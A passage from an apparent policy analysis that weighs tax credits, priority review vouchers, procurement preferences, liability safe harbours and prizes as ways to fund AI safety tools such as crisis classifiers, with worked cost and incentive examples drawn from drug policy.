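A narrower proposal came from an advocacy group in March 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give companies a 25% credit for research in eight areas, including security, alignment, data privacy and bias. To qualify, a company would have to:

1. spend more on this research than it did the year before
2. publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them
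3. maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models.

The credit would expire after ten years, so that Congress would have to review it.

Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's big budget bill, and that Republicans would probably accept a financial incentive more easily than regulation. The bill became law in July 2025. Cilluffo and colleagues' overview mentions deductions for research costs but no credit for AI safety. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) lists four federal research credits, none specifically for AI safety.

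The political case for credits has since weakened. Arbel argued in April 2026 that there was little organised appetite for mandates. By September, senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), and California had passed Adam's Law. Credits may still be easier to pass, but they are no longer the only option politicians will consider.

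### What a credit on increases would pay

The most obvious objection to a research tax credit is that it pays companies for work they already planned. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written by Haykel for Americans for Responsible Innovation, responds that comparing a company's spending with the previous year's ensures that the credit encourages new research. The effect depends on whether the 25% credit applies only to the increase or to all of the year's spending.

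Suppose a tax credit applies only to increases in spending, and two companies each spent $40 million last year. The first raises its spending to $50 million and keeps it there. The second alternates between $50 million and $30 million, so its average stays at $40 million.

| Year | First company's spending | Credit | Second company's spending | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50m | $2.5m | $50m | $2.5m |
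| 2 | $50m | $0 | $30m | $0 |
| 3 | $50m | $0 | $50m | $5m |
| 4 | $50m | $0 | $30m | $0 |
| Total | $200m | $2.5m | $160m | $7.5m |

The first company does $40 million of extra research and receives $2.5 million, while the second receives three times as much by moving projects from one year to another, without doing any extra research.

Even a company that doesn't manipulate the timing of its research spending has little reason to do more research. An extra dollar of research earns a 25-cent credit this year, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar. If the company would have earned the credit next year too, that credit falls by 25 cents. At 10% interest, the net gain is about 2 cents.

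The US made a similar mistake in 1981, when it introduced a 25% credit for research spending above the average of the previous three years. The credit was worth only 3 to 5 cents per extra dollar spent on research between 1981 and 1985, according to *Review of Studies of the Effectiveness of the Research Tax Credit* (1996) by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. GAO estimated that the credit cost $7 billion in tax revenue and led to $1 billion to $2.5 billion of additional research. Some later studies found a much larger response, but GAO judged their data too weak to settle the question. In 1989 Congress stopped basing the credit on recent research spending.

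Haykel's own example applies the 25% rate to all qualifying research, so a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million gets $10 million. A company that raised its spending from $40 million to $40.1 million would receive about $10 million while adding only $100,000 of research. It would get a full 25 cents for each additional dollar, but nearly all of the money would pay for research it was already doing. Haykel also suggests exempting the $10 million from tax, which is much less generous than a $10 million credit because, at the 21% corporate rate, the exemption would save the company only $2.1 million.

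The general research credit still has this problem. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009) found that a substantial part of the money went to research that companies would have done anyway. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the current design targets additional research no better than a flat credit would. But it also cites recent estimates that a 1% fall in the cost of research leads companies to do 2% to 4% more of it. If companies respond that strongly, a simple credit on all qualifying safety research may be worthwhile even though some of the money would go to research they would have done anyway.

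### Ordinary research under a safety label

A company could also claim the credit for research that has little to do with safety, because much of the work that makes a chatbot safer also makes it easier to sell. Training on human ratings, for example, made chatbots both better at following instructions and less likely to give dangerous answers, and a company could call nearly all of it alignment research. Another of the eight areas, "effective human-AI interaction paradigms", could cover the design of an ordinary chat window. If a company relabelled $100 million of such work, a 25% credit would pay it $25 million without any increase in safety work. The baseline rule wouldn't prevent this, because the relabelled work would count as an increase in the first year.

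In Arbel's view, the most serious objection to research subsidies is that companies could relabel existing work as safety research. The reply is that AI companies already have strong incentives to invest in making their systems more powerful, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the damage to their reputation. But a company can relabel existing work just by describing it differently on its tax return, which is confidential.

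According to a summary, the draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) offered two further replies. The proposal would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refine them over time, since waiting for perfect measures would favour capabilities over safety. It would also require detailed documentation and rely on the tax authority's experience of judging research claims. That experience isn't encouraging, as GAO described disputes between companies and the tax authority over the general research credit as "both extensive and acute".

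Publishing the research would let outsiders judge whether it was about safety. But a paper doesn't show how much the work cost, so a company could still inflate its tax credit claim.

The orphan drug credit is harder to abuse because it pays only for trials in people, and only after the FDA has designated the drug, as PolicyRisk's *§45C Clinical Testing Expenses for Certain Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions* explains. A credit for AI safety tools could likewise cover only testing costs, such as those of clinicians' ratings and staged rollouts with a comparison group. If companies had to register each trial in advance, they would have trouble passing off ordinary product development as a test of a crisis classifier.

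### Companies that owe no tax

Like the orphan drug credit, a tax credit for safety research is worth little to a company without profits. Most young tool makers are unprofitable, and some of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, have been too.

American companies can carry unused research credits forward for up to 20 years, but a tool maker may not survive that long. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of success and, if it succeeds, will first owe income tax in five years. At 10% interest, each dollar of credit it carries forward is worth about 21 cents today.

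Under the general research credit, a young company with at most $5 million in revenue can instead use up to $500,000 of the credit a year to reduce the Social Security tax it pays as an employer. That tax is 6.2% of most wages, so a tool maker with a $3 million payroll would owe at most $186,000. If it spent $12 million on research over three years, a 25% credit would come to $1 million a year, and the company would have to wait to use most of it.

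Haykel proposes letting companies with losses receive the credit in cash or sell it to a company that owes tax. A cash credit would lower the tool maker's cost from $12 million to $9 million. That is still more than its expected revenue from four buyers, which is $4 million if they can copy the tool and $8 million if they can't. A 50% credit, the rate the Orphan Drug Act originally offered for clinical trials, would lower the cost to $6 million, which expected revenue would cover only if copying were banned.

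But Haykel describes the credit as being for developers of the most advanced AI models, which would exclude most tool makers and companion apps. The publication rule would also work badly for tool makers, because publishing their method would give away their only product.

### Small sums beside large budgets

Arbel argues that a safety credit could influence AI companies even though it may seem small next to what they spend on building more powerful systems. Drug companies didn't lack money in 1983 either, but the orphan drug credit changed where they spent their next dollar. A safety credit could similarly change how a research director assigns the next team of engineers.

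The earlier model of an AI company's spending supports this reply. The company chose to spend $18 million on safety tools because it paid for only a tenth of the harm. With a 25% credit on all of that spending, each dollar of protection costs the company 75 cents. The company then spends $24 million, and the remaining harm falls from $200 million to $150 million. The government pays $6 million, of which $4.6 million goes toward spending that would have happened anyway. Society still gains, since about $6 million of extra protection prevents $50 million of harm. The size of the company's other budgets doesn't affect the calculation.

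However, the best level of spending in the model was $64 million, and reaching it would take a 90% credit. If the company pays for 3% or less of the harm, a 25% credit has no effect, because even after the credit, each dollar of protection costs the company more than it saves.

The model also includes only one constraint, money. A $2.5 million credit won't get a company to use its computers for a safety project if it would earn $5 million more by using them to train its next AI model instead.

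AI companies already receive subsidies for their other research. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the general research tax credit is worth an average of 8.2% of additional research spending. For a company that spends $2 billion on qualifying research, that would be about $164 million, compared with $10 million from a 25% credit on $40 million of safety research. OpenAI wants the general credit to cover more of its computing costs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*.

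A subsidy can make an AI race more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds that subsidising a developer who cares much more about safety than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one who cares only somewhat more can often do harm. The paper is about the price of computing power, which a developer can use to make its systems either safer or more powerful. A tax credit restricted to safety research would carry less of this risk, unless the company cut its own safety budget and spent the savings elsewhere.

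In Tsoy's model, subsidies raise both safety investment and companies' profits, but they require public money. Minimum standards also raise investment, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider of an AI model out of the market.

### Whether the money would reach users in crisis

Both tax proposals cover AI safety in general. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel name system-wide failures, malicious use and loss of human control as the gravest risks. Arbel's suggested properties for certification include resistance to hostile inputs and safeguards against misuse, but not good responses to delusions or suicidal thoughts. None of the eight areas in the 2025 proposal mentions mental health, although research on crisis classifiers could probably qualify under "AI safety".

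If every area of safety work earns the same tax credit, companies will choose the projects that benefit them most. Business customers pay for protection against hackers, but improving how a model responds to a user's delusion brings in hardly any revenue. The orphan drug incentives had a similar weakness, because they increased research most for the less rare of the eligible diseases.

Existing research priorities suggest the same. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies significant gaps in research on AI in healthcare and on AI's persuasive and addictive features. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched conference papers and found that at most 0.5% of those on AI safety dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. If credits followed the same pattern, no more than $500,000 of every $100 million would go to such work. However, their count was probably too low, and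 companies don't publish everything they do.

A research credit also doesn't pay for running a safeguard. It could help fund the development of a better classifier, but not the staff who review its alerts or the checks that each helpline still works.

Grants may work better than tax credits for research that no single company would find worthwhile. Trout argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because its costs come early and its benefits spread to others, which is the standard case for public grants. A grant also lets the government choose the research question, which a tax credit leaves to the company.

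### Harms defined narrowly enough to qualify

A legislature could instead reserve the credit for rare harms, but it would then have to define "rare." If it copied the limit of 200,000 people, the same harm would qualify at every small companion app but not at a chatbot with a billion users. At the rates OpenAI reported, a chatbot that size would have 700,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

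A limit based on the share of users would encourage slicing, in which a company divides one harm into narrower ones that each qualify. Suppose a harm qualifies if it affects less than 0.1% of users in a week. Possible psychosis or mania, at 0.07%, would qualify, but suicidal planning or intent, at 0.15%, would not. A company could divide the suicidal group into users under 30, say 0.08% of all users, and older users, at 0.07%. It could then claim the credit for two classifiers that were really one. As with diseases, companies would be most tempted to slice harms just above the limit.

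Harms are easier to divide into smaller categories than diseases are. A drug company usually needs a medical reason to treat a group of patients separately, but an AI company can divide its users by age, language, time of day or topic of conversation. The AI company also controls how cases are counted. If it set its detector to flag only the most explicit messages, the measured rate of suicidal intent could fall below 0.1% even without dividing users into groups. For diseases, researchers outside the company can usually estimate the number of patients.

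Some narrow categories would be justified. A classifier trained on English conversations may miss warnings in another language, and teenagers may express distress differently from adults. A tax authority could require a company claiming the credit to show that the general tool performs badly for the group in question and that the new tool does better. That evidence would justify a separate category, much as a real biological difference justifies a separate drug.

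The legislature could also define eligible tools by a published list of severe outcomes, such as suicide, psychosis and hospital admission, instead of limiting the number of people affected. The list would describe the target better than a cutoff for rarity, because having few patients directly limits a drug's sales, but the market for a safety tool is small mainly because AI companies pay for so little of the harm. If the credit applied once to each tool, however many groups of users it protected, a company would gain nothing by dividing users into smaller groups.

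## Priority review vouchers and similar privileges

Tax credits cost public money, so they have to fit in a budget. In 2007 the US Congress began rewarding companies for neglected medicines without direct spending. A company that wins FDA approval for a medicine against a tropical disease receives a priority review voucher, the right to a faster review of another drug. The company can sell the voucher, sometimes for hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress extended the idea to rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to medicines against biological, chemical and nuclear threats in 2016.

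A similar reward could suit makers of AI safety tools, because their income would no longer depend on what AI companies will pay for the tools themselves.

### How a company earns and uses a voucher

GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020) describes the process:

1. A company develops a drug for an eligible disease. The drug must itself deserve priority review, and the FDA must not have approved its active ingredient before.
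2. The FDA approves the drug and grants the voucher in the approval letter.
3. The company keeps the voucher for another of its drugs or sells it. A voucher can change hands any number of times.
4. The final owner gives the FDA at least 90 days' notice and pays an extra fee, which was about $2.5 million in 2019.
5. The FDA aims to review the owner's chosen drug in six months instead of ten. It can still reject the drug.

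In March 2015, United Therapeutics received a voucher for Unituxin, which treats a childhood cancer. It sold the voucher to AbbVie that August for $350 million. By September 2019, companies had used 16 of the 31 vouchers awarded by then, and 12 of the 16 had changed hands first. The companies used these vouchers on drugs for common conditions such as type 2 diabetes and arthritis.

### What four months are worth

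A buyer will pay up to the extra profit it expects from launching its drug sooner. Suppose the drug would earn *π* a year, the voucher saves *m* months, the FDA approves the drug with probability *q*, and the extra fee is *f*. The voucher is then worth about

*q* × *π* × *m*/12 − *f*

For a drug that would earn $600 million a year and has a 90% chance of approval, saving four months is worth about $178 million.

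This is only a rough guide. Most drugs take years to reach their highest sales, so the first four months may bring in little. But if the patent expires on a fixed date, an earlier launch gives the drug four more months near its peak before generic copies arrive, although profit ten years from now is worth much less today. A drug that reaches the market before a rival may also keep more customers for years, and three companies told GAO they might use a voucher for this reason.

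The price also depends on how many vouchers are for sale. Suppose six drugs are due for review, and a voucher would be worth $350 million, $250 million, $180 million, $120 million, $90 million and $60 million to their makers. The owner of the only voucher can get at least $250 million, because two companies would pay that much. If three vouchers are for sale, each sells for between $120 million and $180 million, because the sellers need a third buyer. With five, the price falls to between $60 million and $90 million.

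Much of the benefit can therefore go to the buyers. If a voucher sells for $120 million, the company with the most valuable drug gains $230 million, almost twice what the developer of the neglected medicine receives.

A voucher's price does not depend on how much good the neglected medicine does. A voucher awarded for a travellers' cholera vaccine sold for $290 million in 2016. In 2014, one awarded for a treatment for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that mainly affects poor people, sold for $125 million.

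### Prices and the lapse of 2024

Ridley, one of the economists who originally proposed the vouchers, reports in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (2017) that the first four sold for an average of about $200 million. Prices then fell and later partly recovered.

| Date of sale | Disclosed prices |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $67.5m, $125m |
| 2015 | $245m, $350m |
| 2016 | $290m |
| February 2017 to September 2019 | $80m to $130m |
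| Autumn 2026 | $190m |

The growing supply probably contributed to the fall. The FDA awarded eight vouchers in the 2018 fiscal year, more than in any previous year. Egetis Therapeutics made the $190 million sale, and Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell another voucher for $195 million, according to RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*.

The recovery may be partly due to Congress. The tropical scheme is permanent, but the much larger scheme for rare childhood diseases needs regular renewal. It had produced 63 vouchers for 47 diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). Congress let it expire on 20 December 2024. The House of Representatives approved a renewal a year later, but the bill stalled in the Senate. A government funding law revived the scheme on 3 February 2026.

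A lapse in a voucher program's authorization can make existing vouchers more valuable by threatening the supply of new ones, but it also makes the reward less certain for companies still developing a drug. The FDA can now award pediatric disease vouchers only until 30 September 2029, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program*. GAO cites an industry estimate that a drug takes over a decade to develop on average, so a company that starts now would typically need the program to be renewed at least once more.

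Suppose a company is about to start testing a drug in people. The drug has a 10% chance of success, the company would receive the voucher in five years, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that the scheme will still exist then. Discounted at 10% a year, a $190 million voucher adds only about $7 million to the project's value today. For a company with a 60% chance of approval next year, when the scheme is certain to be running, the voucher adds about $104 million. A voucher should therefore do more to get nearly finished drugs approved than to start new research.

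### Whether vouchers led to more research

The studies GAO reviewed broadly fit that prediction. A 2017 study found that the number of new drugs for tropical diseases entering human trials did not increase after the scheme began, and their share of all drugs in development fell slightly. A 2019 study of rare childhood diseases found no increase in the number of drugs starting or completing trials. However, drugs that could earn a voucher were more likely than drugs for rare adult diseases to move from the first phase of trials to the second, and they moved through all three phases faster.

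A 2018 study concluded that incentives other than vouchers would work better for medicines against biological and other threats. Public funders were already supporting 25 of the 26 such medicines in human trials.

In *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development* (2018), the FDA economists Kerr, Henry and Miller reached a more favourable result for tropical diseases by also counting laboratory and animal research. They found that companies started 21 projects a year on the more common tropical diseases between 2000 and 2006, and 53 a year over the next decade. For diseases with fewer than ten million cases a year, the number rose from two to 12.

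Research on other infectious diseases grew too, so the voucher can't explain the whole increase. Kerr and colleagues' statistical comparison suggests that the voucher had some effect, mainly on the less common tropical diseases, but they weren't fully confident in their model. Project starts jumped in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and in 2016, after several had sold for very high prices. They also jumped in 2013, but the researchers couldn't identify a reason.

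Few of these projects had produced a medicine by the time of the study, and about 85% had failed or hadn't reached human trials. The two sets of findings are compatible, because vouchers may have encouraged cheap early research that rarely reached a trial.

All seven drug developers GAO interviewed said vouchers influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. All seven had an interest in keeping the schemes. Still, the claim of influence is credible for a small nonprofit that relied entirely on selling its voucher to make its drug available. For a large company with other sources of income, the money from a sale may be a bonus for work it would have done anyway.

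### Vouchers for medicines already in use

A company can earn a voucher for a medicine that is new to the US but has long been used elsewhere. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) examined all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded up to 2024. About half of the products were already in use in a country where the disease is common. For example, doctors abroad had been prescribing benznidazole for Chagas disease since 1971, but the FDA did not approve it until 2017.

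The leishmaniasis drug miltefosine shows how profitable a voucher can be. The World Health Organization helped develop the drug, and India approved it in 2002. Paladin Labs bought it for $8.5 million in 2008, and Knight Therapeutics later took it over. Knight submitted existing studies to the FDA, won approval in 2014 and sold the resulting voucher for $125 million.

The money didn't solve the shortages. Asian health programmes had to order up to 200,000 capsules at a time, and the drug's registration reportedly lapsed in parts of Africa and Latin America. A course costs about $48,000 in the US and $1.33 in Pakistan. The law doesn't require the winner of a tropical disease voucher to make the medicine affordable or supply it to the countries that need it. The scheme for rare childhood diseases has a weak safeguard, which lets the FDA revoke a voucher if the company doesn't market the drug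 in the US within a year.

Some of the rewarded medicines were new and important. Patients in more than 150 countries have received about 800,000 courses of bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug that earned a voucher in 2012. But charities and public agencies also helped fund it, so it might have succeeded without the voucher.

Goh and colleagues recommend abolishing the tropical disease voucher scheme. If Congress keeps it, they would exclude medicines with a long history of use abroad and require recipients to commit to affordable prices or to registration in the affected countries. However, one company told GAO that limiting vouchers to medicines first approved in the US would delay access in the countries that need them most, because developers would wait for FDA approval before applying elsewhere.

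### Reviewers' time

A voucher moves a drug ahead of others that may matter more to patients. The FDA told GAO in 2016 that the voucher scheme for rare childhood diseases placed a substantial strain on its workload. Brennan (2016) reported the agency's opposition in *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers*.

Companies had paid the FDA almost $44 million in extra fees for the 16 vouchers used by 2019. But the agency can't predict whether the next voucher will be for an arthritis drug or an HIV drug, and 90 days' notice may not be enough to find a qualified reviewer. The overall burden was small, since voucher reviews made up less than 1% of the FDA's reviews each year from 2011 to 2018.

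### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 the FDA created a different kind of voucher without asking Congress. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, the FDA promises to review a company's drug within one to two months, and the company can't sell the voucher or use it for another drug. A drug can qualify by meeting one of five national priorities, which include unmet medical needs, affordability and manufacturing in the US.

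The argument for the FDA's National Priority Voucher program is that it gets important drugs to patients sooner. Officials choose which drugs to speed up, whereas a saleable voucher goes to whichever company will pay most. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA approved 12 of the 22 drugs it selected, including the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, and that the program saved eight months or more for several of them.

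Critics object to how much discretion the FDA's leaders have in awarding national priority vouchers. Public Citizen's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) points out that making a drug in America doesn't make it safer. The scheme also drew scrutiny over whether it favoured companies that met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. Grail Sipes, a former FDA official, warns in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* that the scheme invites lawsuits because its criteria are vague and no specific law authorises it. For example, a company could sue if a rival received a voucher and it did not.

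The other worry is that the reviews are too fast. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Two consumer groups cite research linking the FDA's older fast-track routes to more safety warnings after approval. Public Citizen puts the increase at 48%, and CSPI (2026) puts it at 38%. Drugs on those routes often treat more serious diseases, however, so haste may not be the only cause. In January 2026 the FDA delayed two reviews under the new scheme after its scientists raised concerns, which suggests that the deadline was unrealistic but also that staff could resist it.

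The scheme is a poor incentive for research because a company can't know in advance whether it will qualify. In *Comments on the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, Schiller (2026) told the FDA that clear selection rules would make companies more likely to take part. Industry groups also asked for more transparency (RAPS, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*). The scheme could also undercut the older vouchers, since a company that can get a two-month review for free has no reason to pay $190 million for a six-month one.

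The future of this voucher program is in doubt. The FDA has awarded no vouchers under it since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department says that the program is continuing and that the FDA is still refining it.

### AI companies have no compulsory review to skip

A drug voucher has value because drug makers have to wait for the FDA's review, but AI companies face no such wait in the US. They can choose to submit their most advanced models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, before release (Sexton 2026, *Check Before Launch*). CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic reviews, and companies can stop cooperating at any time. The outside audits promised under the White House accord are also voluntary.

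The government can still block a model. On 12 June 2026, after another company found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the government used export controls that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Emergency powers like these can't be the basis for a voucher, because a company can't plan to skip a review that may never happen.

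China comes closer to having a gatekeeper. Rules it adopted in 2023 require many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. But the rules focus heavily on political content, so they don't test how well a chatbot handles a crisis.

In the US, a compulsory review would probably need a new law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) says it is unclear what existing authority would let the president require one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would license private organisations to check AI companies' safety claims. A licensed organisation that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. But as Sexton points out, the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough.

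Congress could require a waiting period before AI releases and reward tool makers with the right to shorten it. Suppose the standard review took four months, a voucher cut it to one, and each month of earlier release were worth $50 million to an AI company. The voucher would then be worth $150 million. The classifier in the earlier example costs $12 million to develop and has a one-in-three chance of success, so the expected reward would be $50 million, more than enough to justify the investment.

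But every company without a voucher would have to wait. If the industry released 12 models a year, a four-month delay for each would cost it $2.4 billion. Users would also have to wait for new models, which may handle delusions more safely than the old ones. It would make no sense to create such an expensive review just to give vouchers a value, so the review would have to be worthwhile for its own sake.

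### Speeding up the most powerful models

If a compulsory review existed, a voucher for a faster one could weaken it. Suppose one new model in 20 has a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm. A full review catches 90% of these flaws and a fast one catches 80%. Each voucher adds 0.05 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $50 million, to the expected harm. If the classifier that earned the voucher prevents $20 million of harm a year at each of four companies, it prevents $240 million over three years, and the exchange is still worthwhile. If the flaw would cause $100 billion of harm, the fast review adds $500 million to the expected harm, which is more than the classifier prevents.

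Letting companies trade vouchers would make this problem worse. The company that expects to earn the most from an early release will usually bid the most for a voucher, and its model may well be the most powerful one under review. Drug vouchers are less risky in this way because a bad drug harms only the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it. A model that helps someone build a weapon could harm people who never used it.

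A safer voucher would move a model up the queue without reducing the time spent testing it. It would be valuable only if the reviewer had a backlog, and it would make rival companies wait longer. The government would then have a reason to leave the reviewer short of staff, since clearing the backlog would make the vouchers worthless.

Legislators could instead make the voucher redeemable for something else AI companies need from the government, such as a faster decision on a data centre permit. This wouldn't affect model testing, but officials could have less time to consider neighbours' objections. The only likely buyers would also be the few companies that build large data centres. If only one of them needed a permit in a given year, the tool maker would have to accept whatever it offered.

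Any such scheme would also need stricter conditions than the drug vouchers have. Otherwise, a firm could earn a voucher for repackaging a helpline directory that AI companies already use, much as Knight earned one for miltefosine, or for building a classifier that no company ever installs. To prevent both, the government could award vouchers only for new tools that several AI companies have used and that have produced better results in a trial.

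### Preference in government purchasing

Governments buy AI products, so they can favour safer ones without creating a new review. They could make good performance in a crisis a condition of bidding, or give it extra weight when they compare bids. Suppose a federal contract would bring an AI company $200 million in profit, and meeting the safety standard would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 50%. Meeting the standard then adds $20 million in expected profit, which is more than the classifier costs to develop.

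The same purchasing preference has no effect on a companion app that is never sold to the government. It may also protect the wrong people, because a company could install the classifier only in the version it sells to the government, and civil servants who use a chatbot to summarise documents face little risk of a delusional spiral. A purchasing rule would help ordinary users only if it also covered the company's consumer products.

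Schools and public health services are better placed to use this approach, because they buy products for people who may be vulnerable. A school district that requires a chatbot to do well on hidden crisis tests directly protects its own students. Small districts could share the cost of testing and publish one list of acceptable products, which private schools and parents could also use.

Purchasing decisions also leave room for favouritism. Sexton asks whether the government treated Fable 5 more harshly because of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. AI companies won't invest in meeting a safety standard if they suspect political loyalty matters more. As with the National Priority Voucher, published criteria would make the reward more credible.

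### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Governments can also offer companies a safe harbour, which protects them from certain lawsuits if they meet a stated standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for developers of the most advanced AI systems. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over their customers' misuse of the systems. Joining would be voluntary, and certifiers could compete using different methods.

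Ball argues that private certifiers could adapt faster than a single government regulator. They would assess each company as a whole rather than individual models, which makes sense when companies update their models almost every week. But competition between certifiers could reward leniency. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, though Sexton warns that verifiers paid by the companies they audit could approve them without real scrutiny.

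As it stands, the proposal would do little about rare harms. Someone who becomes deluded during an ordinary conversation hasn't misused the product, so the developer would gain no protection against that person's claim. A company might argue that a suicidal user who got around its safeguards had misused its chatbot, so the law would need to specify in advance whether such cases count as misuse.

A legislature could extend the safe harbour to claims by injured users, for example by providing that a company owes them nothing if it spends a required amount on safety. The result would depend heavily on the standard. In the earlier model of an AI company's spending, the best level for society was $64 million a year.

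| Share of the harm the company pays without certification | Spending without certification | Spending if the standard is $64m | Spending if the standard is $40m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $51m | $64m | $40m |
| 25% | $37m | $37m (doesn't join) | $40m |
| 10% | $18m | $18m (doesn't join) | $18m (doesn't join) |

The strict standard has the same effect as the negligence rule discussed earlier. The weaker standard attracts more companies, but a company that would otherwise have paid for half the harm cuts its spending from $51 million to $40 million, which raises the remaining harm from $40 million to about $68 million. Its injured users also lose their right to compensation. Under either standard, the company that pays for only a tenth of the harm has no reason to join.

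Start-ups with few assets would also have little reason to join. A safe harbour is therefore most useful after courts or legislatures have made companies pay for more of the harm. It could then give companies certainty in advance about how much care is enough, which a negligence rule does not. A tool maker could benefit too, since a certifier that required a tested crisis classifier would create several customers at once.

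Certifiers might also help companies learn from one another. Ball notes that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange safety information directly, and that a government body or private certifier could act as an intermediary. For rare harms, that intermediary could collect failed conversations from every company, remove personal details, and use them to build tests that a small company would have too few cases to develop alone.

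## Prizes and advance market commitments

Prizes and purchase commitments require only money and a credible promise to pay, so charities and groups of companies could offer them as well as governments, whereas only a government can grant the rewards behind vouchers and safe harbours. The funder pays nothing unless someone produces a tool that works.

### Three ways to pay for a result

A prize is a lump sum paid for reaching a stated goal. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a future product or top up its price, so the supplier earns more if it delivers more. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) calls the distinction fuzzy, but says that prizes aim mainly at invention and commitments at production. Under a subscription, the buyer pays a fixed yearly fee for access to a product, however much it uses.

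To get a better crisis classifier, a funder could offer a one-time prize of $30 million, a subscription of $10 million a year to keep the classifier available to everyone, or an advance market commitment of $2 million a year for each AI company that installs it. The prize winner keeps the money even if no company installs the classifier. A subscription also pays the developer whether or not companies install it, but the funder can cancel when the classifier goes out of date. Under an advance market commitment, the developer earns nothing until an AI company installs the classifier.

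### When pull funding is cheaper than push funding

*Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) models a funder who wants a particular invention but can't tell which firms are likely to produce it. Each firm knows its own research cost, *c*, and chance of success, *p*. The funder offers every entrant a grant *R* and pays an extra *x* for success. A firm enters if *R* + *px* is at least *c*.

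A grant attracts any firm with low enough costs, even one that will almost certainly fail, whereas a reward for success attracts firms whose costs are low relative to their chances. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, is one in four for half of the firms and one in twenty for the other half, regardless of their costs. If the funder has used only grants, another dollar of grants raises the expected number of successes in proportion to the average of *p*, which is 0.15. Another dollar of expected reward payments raises it in proportion to the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*, which is about 0.22. The cheapest scheme therefore nearly always includes some rewards for success, known as pull funding, and often combines them with grants.

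If the funder can use only one kind of funding, pull funding is cheaper when there are many firms or when a modest chance of success is enough. Grants are cheaper when there are few firms or when the funder wants to be as sure of success as possible, since even a huge reward won't attract a firm with almost no chance of succeeding. Few firms make tools for chatbot users in crisis, which favours grants.

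Sayed and Snyder assume that firms never run out of cash and never misuse a grant. A tool maker that can't pay its clinicians until it wins needs push funding, such as a grant. But grants can be stolen or diverted, as happened in a $60 million American aid programme for a malaria vaccine. The model also assumes that the funder can describe the invention in advance. That is possible for a detector with measurable error rates, but much harder for an explanation of how conversations turn false beliefs into delusions.

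### How many firms a prize attracts

Suppose a funder offers $60 million, which all successful entrants will share equally. An attempt costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, independent of the others. With *n* entrants, each can expect to win

$60 million × (1 − 0.75^*n*) / *n*

With four entrants this comes to $10.25 million, slightly more than the cost. A fifth would reduce it to $9.15 million, so only four enter. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%.

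| Prize | Entrants | Chance of success | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| $45m | 1 | 25% | $11m |
| $60m | 4 | 68% | $41m |
| $80m | 6 | 82% | $66m |
| $100m | 9 | 92% | $92m |

A prize below $40 million would attract no firms, because even a firm with no competitors would expect to lose money. Doubts about the sponsor and delays in payment both make a prize worth less to firms. If firms see a 20% chance that the sponsor will break its promise, the $60 million prize is worth $48 million to them and only two enter. If they trust the sponsor but must wait three years for the money, at 10% interest the prize is worth $45 million and only one enters.

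Four grants of $10 million would give the same 68% chance of success for $40 million, if the funder could identify four equally good firms. If half of the applicants had only a 5% chance and the funder chose at random, the chance of success would fall to 48%. Those weaker firms would ignore the prize, because their expected winnings would be only $3 million (5% of $60 million).

Sayed and Snyder also show that a shared pot minimises how much money the funder has to set aside. To attract the same four firms with a separate prize for each success, the funder would have to offer about $41 million per prize. The average payout would be the same, but the funder would need $164 million in reserve in case all four succeeded.

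### What prizes have achieved

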